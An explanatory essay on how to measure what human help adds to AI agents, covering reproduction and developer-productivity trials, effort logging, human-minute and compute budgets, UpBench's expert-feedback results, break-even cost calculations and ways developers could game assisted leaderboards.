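*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) starts from CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can rerun the code behind a scientific paper and obtain the published result. The best agents passed 97% to 100% of the tasks in an updated version, so the researchers asked whether such an agent would also speed up a person doing this work.

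Five of the researchers acted as participants. Each worked on ten papers, trying to reproduce a chosen result from each, five with an agent (OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4) and five without, in a random order fixed in advance. This made 50 attempts across 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Nobody worked on a paper they had seen while selecting papers for the study. The agent was a bounded system because it was prompted to consult the person if it couldn't get past an obstacle after two or three tries.

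Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. Five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the three-hour limit unfinished, and none of the sessions with it did, so the real ratio is probably higher.

In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did everything itself once the person had started it. In the other six, the person contributed more. One person had to clarify the scope of the task, and another had to redirect the agent after a major error. In a third session, the agent spent a long time on the wrong approach, then stopped as instructed and proposed a different one. The person agreed, and the new approach worked.

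Most of the time savings therefore seem to come from the agent working alone rather than from collaboration. The study had no separate agent-alone condition, so we don't know how much the people added. Their help raised the completion rate from 76% to 100% if the agent would have failed all six of those sessions without it, and not at all if the agent would have finished them all. Rerunning the agent on the same papers with nobody to consult would narrow that range with little effort.

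Nadgir and colleagues had no verified results to check against beyond the papers themselves, so a quick but faulty reproduction would count as a success. The participants, who were also the study's authors, knew when they had the agent and may have expected it to help. One bias works against the agent, because the study measured how long each session lasted, not how long the person was busy. Someone whose agent needs no help can do other work in the meantime, so the saving in human effort could be much larger than a factor of two.

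### METR's trials with software developers

METR's developer trials compare people with and without AI on their normal work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%).

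METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust the trial's results.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
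| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

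Random assignment can't correct this, because it happens after the developers have decided what to submit. In an invented example, half of a developer's tasks take 10 hours without AI and 9 with it, while the other half take 20 hours without and 2 with. If the developer submits only the first kind, the trial would measure a saving of 10%, although the saving across all the work is 63%.

It had also become difficult to record how long each task took. Some developers ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, so the hours recorded for a single task were not very informative. METR (2026) concludes that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but that the new data are very weak evidence of how much more.

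Asking people directly doesn't solve the problem. In a survey by METR (2026) that May, the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in the first trial had felt faster while working more slowly.

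METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, randomly assigns each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. All participants work on the same task, speeding up a script that trains a model. Each has eight hours of active human time, which avoids the problem of counting the hours when only the agent is working. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

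This design gives nobody a reason to refuse or to hold back tasks, but it drops the person-alone condition. It can therefore show how much more useful one model is than another, but not how much either helps compared with working unaided. It also can't show whether Fable 5 would have done as well without a person. The comparison between models may be enough for a company choosing between two assistants that its staff will use anyway, though one task is a narrow basis for the choice.

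### Varying how much direction people give

Another way to measure people's contribution is to increase it in steps. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this with a research agent that had to create a benchmark. The agent, running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, wrote ten tasks and revised them over ten rounds. Muse Spark itself and a weaker model tried to solve the tasks, and Muse Spark also checked their quality. A good benchmark had to pass the quality checks and be difficult, so lower scores for the models solving it meant the agent had done better.

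The table gives the scores of Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the revisions, on the best version from each run. One subject was judging whether scientists had answered their reviewers' criticisms, and the other was avoiding research ideas that had already failed.

| Human direction before the run | Reviewers' criticisms | Failed research ideas |
|---|---|---|
| None; the agent chose its own subject | 98.0 | 98.0 |
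| One sentence stating the aim | 83.1 | 90.7 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | 65.9 | 84.4 |

More specific direction produced harder benchmarks on both subjects. The first row is weak evidence because it comes from a single run on a subject the agent chose, which may have been easier. Comparing one sentence of direction with detailed instructions is safer because the subject stays the same. But people supplied the source material as well as the instructions, so the experiment can't separate the value of their judgement from that of their documents. It also had no condition in which people built a benchmark without the agent.

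A further experiment isolates the human contribution better. The agent was building a benchmark about hidden faults in code for training models, and it had stopped making progress after five rounds. Li and colleagues then split the run into two branches. The agent continued alone in one and received three instructions from a person in the other: give the solver a job lasting several hours, use complete source files instead of extracts, and grade the repairs by how the code behaves. Muse Spark scored 88.1 on the best benchmark from the unaided branch and 64.2 on the best one from the guided branch. Nemotron, which had not been used to give the agent feedback, scored 83.8 and 48.8.

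Both branches had the same subject, sources and earlier work, so none of these can explain the gap. Chance could explain part of it, since the researchers split only one run. They also stepped in when the agent was stuck, when advice is likely to help most.

If testers can copy the environment, they can use this method on a bounded system instead of rerunning its stopped tasks from the start. Each time the system stops for a person, they can save its state and make two copies, giving one the person's answer and telling the other to continue alone. Running each copy several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance. The comparison measures what the person's answer added when the system asked for it, without crediting the person for work the agent had already done.

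## Comparing systems at equal human effort

If two systems each pass 80% of their tasks with a person's help, a comparison of success rates alone would rank them equally, even if one took two minutes of the person's time per task and the other took an hour.

In *From Task Success to Productive Success*, Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026) studied sessions in which people worked with AI systems on travel plans, data tables, literature summaries and charts. They estimated the person's effort in each session as the number of tokens the person wrote plus half the number the AI system wrote, because reading is faster than writing. Among travel plans with the top quality score, this estimate ranged from 854 to 60,324, a factor of about 70.

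Asking people afterwards doesn't reliably reveal differences in effort. Among sessions of similar quality, people doing the first three tasks were somewhat less satisfied when a session had taken more effort. People who made charts were more confident in the result when it had taken more effort. The other four ratings had no clear relationship with effort. Testers therefore have to record effort during the session.

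### What to log

Take two invented systems, Solo and Relay, which settle disputed supplier invoices with the same model. Solo is autonomous, and a clerk can only review its finished work. Relay is bounded and stops for a clerk's information, corrections and approval. A log of Relay settling one invoice might look like this:

| Time | Event | Clerk active | Relay waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Relay starts work | 0 min | 0 min |
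| 9:04 | It asks which of two contracts applies; the clerk is in a meeting | 0 min | 15 min |
| 9:19 | The clerk finds the contract and answers | 2 min | 2 min |
| 9:27 | Relay shows a draft; the clerk corrects the tax rate | 3 min | 3 min |
| 9:36 | Relay asks to send the payment; the clerk checks and approves | 1 min | 1 min |

The clerk was active for 6 minutes, Relay waited for 21, and the job took 37 from start to finish. The firm that pays the clerk cares most about the 6 minutes, while a supplier waiting for money cares most about the 37. Active time should include reading, checking and looking things up. Software that stops the clock whenever the keyboard is idle would miss time the clerk spends searching a paper file, so a start button and a few audited screen recordings are safer.

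The log also contains one question, one correction and one approval. These counts help to explain where the minutes went, but they are a poor substitute for them. *JarvisBench* (2026), a test of assistants that pass requests between a user and working agents, divides the gain in score by the number of requests to the user:

attention efficiency = (score with the assistant − score without it) / (100 × requests per task)

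If three requests raise a score from 60 to 72 out of 100, the result is a gain of 0.04 per request. Useless questions lower the result because every request counts. But a quick question such as "economy or business?" counts the same as a request to check a forty-page contract. A developer could also improve the result by packing ten questions into one message.

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) grades an agent's questions by how much effort the user needs to answer them. A simulated user rates a question as low effort if the answer was already in the full version of the request, and as high effort if the answer requires outside information. A session gets the highest rating of any question in it. It also counts as high effort if the agent gives a wrong answer to a vague request without asking anything, because the user then has to find and fix the mistake. Without that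 rule, a system that guessed wrong would appear to require no effort from the user.

A limit on steps can penalize an agent for talking to someone, even if the conversation takes little of that person's time. *Collaborative Gym* (2024) gave agents with a simulated partner the same 30-step limit as agents working alone, and those with a partner finished less often. Their finished work was better, by about 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale for one model on two of the tasks, though this may partly reflect which tasks they failed to finish.

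A person can take a large share of the steps without improving the result. In Wu and colleagues' HAS-Bench results, GPT-4.1 gained 53 points on research tasks when the simulated person took 20% of the steps, while Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing on bargaining tasks when the person took 94%.

Benchmarks should count corrections separately from questions, because a user has to notice that something is wrong before correcting it. Imai and colleagues compared the quarter of sessions with the best balance of quality and effort with the worst quarter. Agents asked about 1.8 probing questions per session in both groups, but users had to repair a misunderstanding 0.22 times per session in the best group and 0.83 times in the worst. Effort was part of the ranking, so the worst sessions were longer and gave more opportunities for repairs, which means the difference doesn't prove that well-timed questions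 prevented them.

A log of approvals and rejections also lets researchers calculate other measures later. *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent* (Li and Nakahara, 2026) proposes five measures for work in which an agent suggests a chart and an analyst accepts, rejects or changes it. Four of them, including the efficiency of interventions, need only the log. Li and Nakahara have so far tried the measures only on a simulated analyst.

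Finally, the log should record each person's skill and whether they have seen the task before, because ten minutes from a clerk who negotiated the contract help far more than ten from a new recruit.

### A budget of compute and human minutes

Haupt and Brynjolfsson would limit both computing and human time in their centaur evaluations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab writes this as a production function, the formula economists use to relate a factory's output to its machines and workers:

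Y = f(K, L)

Performance on the task is Y = f(K, L), where K is the compute or token budget and L is the minutes of human time. The agent alone scores f(K, 0), the person alone scores f(0, L), and the two together score f(K, L). The *marginal value* of a human minute is how much Y rises when L increases by one minute and K stays the same.

The budget has to include compute because its cost varies so much. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* compares two agents on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. One cost $1,577 to run and scored 40%, and the other cost $171 and scored 42%. If a test fixed only human minutes, one team could spend heavily on extra attempts while another made only one.

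A tester can compare designs by plotting success rate against the limit on active human minutes per task, with one line for each system and compute held constant. The invented numbers below could be plotted this way.

| Limit per invoice | Solo | Relay | Clerk alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 60% | 42% | 0% |
| 2 minutes | 61% | 54% | 4% |
| 5 minutes | 63% | 66% | 15% |
| 10 minutes | 66% | 78% | 35% |
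| 20 minutes | 69% | 80% | 62% |

Solo leads by 18 points when no clerk is available, and Relay leads by 12 points when a clerk spends ten minutes on each invoice. The two systems score the same at about four minutes. A firm would therefore do better with Solo if its clerks can spare two minutes per invoice, and with Relay if they can spare ten.

The slope of each line shows how much each extra minute of a clerk's time raises success. For Relay, each of the first two minutes adds 6 points, but each minute between ten and twenty adds only 0.2. By then, clerks would do more good by moving on to the next invoice. If a clerk's minute costs $0.50, the firm could also check whether spending another $0.50 on compute would raise success by more.

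Real results can flatten in the same way. On HAS-Bench's research tasks, GPT-4.1 gained 16 passes when it could consult a simulated person, but only one more when that person also volunteered information. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* reports that, in 1,482 sessions with simulated colleagues, adding relevant colleagues could even lower performance when the team had no structure for coordinating their work.

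The tester has to set the limits in advance and assign them at random. Sorting finished sessions by the minutes people used would give a misleading line, because people spend longer on hard tasks and on sessions that are going badly. In Imai and colleagues' sessions, more effort correlated with better literature summaries (0.55) but worse charts (−0.48). People whose charts were going wrong probably talked to the AI system more, so the second correlation doesn't show that talking to it made the charts worse.

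Plotting results across many time limits requires many clerks, because each invoice needs a different clerk every time it appears. Three limits are often enough: zero, the time staff can realistically spare, and about twice that.

### UpBench: one round of expert feedback

UpBench is one of the few benchmarks to report results before and after human help on real paid work. Yi and colleagues took 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed and been paid for on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. All were simple, fixed-price jobs with a single deliverable, in eight fields, including translation, accounting and web development.

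Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and labelled each one critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. An agent completed a job only if it met every critical and important criterion. When an agent failed, a freelancer usually explained what was wrong with its work on each criterion, and the agent tried again. The last two columns below cover this second attempt. The job counts were calculated from the published percentages.

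| Model | First attempt | After one round of feedback | Extra jobs completed | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 37 | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 40 | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 45 | 19.0% |

The rescue rate covers only the failed jobs that got a second attempt. By calculation from the table, about 82% of Claude Sonnet 4's failed jobs and 92% of GPT-5's got one. If Claude Sonnet 4 had retried its remaining failed jobs and rescued them at the same rate, its final score would have been about 54%.

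Nobody tested a retry without feedback, so part of each gain may come simply from trying again. The feedback was also more targeted than a real client's adviser could give, because an adviser would not have the list of failed criteria. The freelancers who graded the work also wrote the feedback, so an agent learned which criteria it had failed before someone judged it on the same criteria again.

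The agents also had no web search and only simple tools. Better-equipped agents might have failed less often alone, leaving fewer failures for a person to fix. Some of the most striking results come from very few jobs. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's rise from 64% to 93% in data science is a difference of four jobs out of 14.

Upwork has a commercial interest in the result, because it earns money when clients hire people. Its technology chief wrote in *Upwork's New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost* (Rabinovich, 2025) that the findings validate the company's "core thesis" of people and AI working together. The 70% in the title is GPT-5's gain of 14 percentage points divided by its low starting score. The same calculation gives 29% for Claude Sonnet 4. Upwork (2025) says that such simple jobs make up less than 6% of the value of work on its platform. None of this makes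 the measurements wrong, but an independent team should run the missing retry.

It is also hard to tell how much human time the gains required. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports an average of 20 minutes of expert time per round of feedback. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* gives 14.5 minutes for a run with human guidance and 3.6 for one without. A 14.5-minute run can't include a 20-minute review, so the 14.5-minute figure probably leaves out some or all of the human work. A log of active minutes would have shown how long people worked.

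The freelancers were also among the best on the platform, each with a perfect job success score. Nobody tested less experienced reviewers, so a company that gives the work to whoever is available may gain less.

### When the help is worth its cost

Help may raise the success rate and still not be worth its cost. Yi and colleagues' break-even value is the extra cost divided by the increase in the chance of success. The help is worthwhile only if a completed job is worth at least that much.

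If help adds $13 to the cost of a job (20 minutes at $39 an hour), the break-even job value with Claude Sonnet 4 is $13 / (0.512 − 0.398), or about $114. It is about $105 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and $94 for GPT-5. According to Upwork, 90% of the jobs had budgets between $10 and $200. A client's budget is only a rough guide to what a job is worth, but all three break-even values fall well inside that range, so whether help is worth its cost would differ from job to job.

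The threshold also changes a great deal with the assumptions. The table changes one at a time for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Assumption | Break-even value |
|---|---|
| Help adds $13 to every job | $114 |
| The expert costs $10.40 an hour instead of $39 | $30 |
| A free automatic check finds the failures, so experts see only the retried jobs | $56 |
| Half of the rescued jobs would have passed on a retry without feedback | $228 |
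| Each failed job also does $50 of harm | $64 |

The $10.40 hourly rate comes from Yi and colleagues' description of their freelancers, who had together earned over $1 million and worked 96,000 hours on Upwork. It is a rough lower figure, because they may have earned well over $1 million. The fourth row leaves out the small cost of running the agent again.

The basic formula omits the harm that a failed job, such as a wrong translation of a safety notice, can do. The last row includes it. If every failure does harm H, the break-even value falls by H.

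Even that undervalues a reviewer who can recognize a failure but can't fix it. Claude Sonnet 4 failed 60.2% of jobs on its first attempt. If a reviewer caught every failure before anyone used the work, a $13 review would pay for itself whenever an unnoticed failure did more than about $22 of harm ($13 / 0.602), even if the second attempt never worked. Real reviewers miss some failures, so the break-even amount would be higher.

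The calculation so far also leaves out the option of hiring a person to do the whole job. Yi and colleagues expect this option to be the best choice for the most valuable work, where even a small chance of failure is expensive.

### How developers could game an assisted score

Once a leaderboard allows human help, a developer can raise a score by improving the help instead of the system. The easiest way is to let an expert do the work. In the invented example, clerks working alone settle 62% of invoices at a limit of 20 minutes, so a system that did nothing could score 62% when paired with a clerk. The organizers should therefore publish the result for people from the same pool working alone at the same limit, and judge the system by how much it improves on that result. They should also record who wrote each part of the final work.

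A developer could raise its system's score by hiring the best helpers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab distinguishes tests where teams bring their own people from tests that use a shared crowd. Bringing a trained specialist makes sense for specialist software, but the score then also depends on how well the team recruits. For a general leaderboard, the organizers should assign helpers at random from one pool and have each helper work with every system. They should list results from teams that bring their own people in a separate table.

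Helpers who have already seen a task would have a further advantage. The blog post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* recommends switching engineers between tests for this reason. Nobody should help with the same task twice, and helpers should declare any task they recognize.

Help that people give before timing begins is harder to detect. In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, Google disclosed that it gave its Gemini system, which solved mathematical olympiad problems, a selected collection of good solutions and some general hints. Human contestants prepare too, but a log of the minutes spent on each problem would not include this help. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that the olympiad's president said the organizers could not validate the methods behind the AI results.

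To limit such help, organizers can require developers to submit a fixed version of the system before anyone sees the tasks. Developers should report the hours they spent preparing it separately from the minutes per task. During the test, helpers should work only through an interface that records everything. Audits should discourage them from exchanging private messages or working on a second screen.

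A team could also run each task several times with a helper and submit the best result. Scientific American describes AI systems that generate several olympiad solutions and choose the strongest. A leaderboard for assisted systems can allow this if the budget includes the human minutes and compute from every attempt, including discarded ones.

### A reporting template

*DelegateEval* (2026), a framework for testing agents that provide services on a professional's behalf, recommends recording the data, tools, compute and human assistance in each condition. It also suggests keeping the model and the professional's resources the same when comparing two platforms. A report on Solo and Relay could begin with what the two tests had in common:

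- *Tasks:* 200 disputed invoices that neither developer had seen.
- *System versions:* the same model and scaffold, fixed before the test.
- *Helpers:* 20 accounts clerks chosen at random from the firm's staff, with a median of four years' experience and two hours' practice on each system. No clerk saw the same invoice twice.
- *Help allowed:* facts, corrections and approvals, up to ten active minutes per invoice. Clerks could not write the settlement themselves.
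- *Clerk alone:* 35% success in ten minutes.
- *Price of a clerk's time:* $0.50 a minute.
- *Unfinished runs:* counted as failures.

The results then need one column for each system. All figures are for the ten-minute limit unless the row says otherwise.

| Result | Solo | Relay |
|---|---|---|
| Success with no clerk | 60% | 42% |
| Success with a clerk | 66% | 78% |
| Active minutes used per invoice | 7.0 | 6.1 |
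| Median time from start to finish | 35 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Questions per invoice | 0 | 1.2 |
| Corrections per invoice | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Approvals per invoice | 0 | 1.0 |
| Compute per invoice with no clerk | $0.90 | $0.70 |
| Compute per invoice with a clerk | $1.00 | $1.10 |
| Wrong payments sent | 14 | 3 |
| Preparation by the developer | 6 hours | 15 hours |
| Break-even value compared with Solo and no clerk | $60 | $18 |

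Relay's 12-point lead with a clerk has a 95% interval of about 3 to 21 points if the results for different invoices are independent. Relay's clerks spent less time than Solo's, so extra help does not explain the lead. Including compute and the clerk's time, Relay with a clerk costs $3.25 more per invoice than Solo without one, and it succeeds 18 points more often. The clerk's help is therefore worth paying for if settling an invoice correctly is worth more than about $18. That threshold would be lower if the firm counted the cost of wrong payments.

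Preparation time matters mainly to firms that settle few invoices. Relay needed nine more hours of preparation, which would cost $270 at the clerks' rate. That adds $1.35 per invoice for a firm that settles 200, but less than three cents per invoice for one that settles 10,000.
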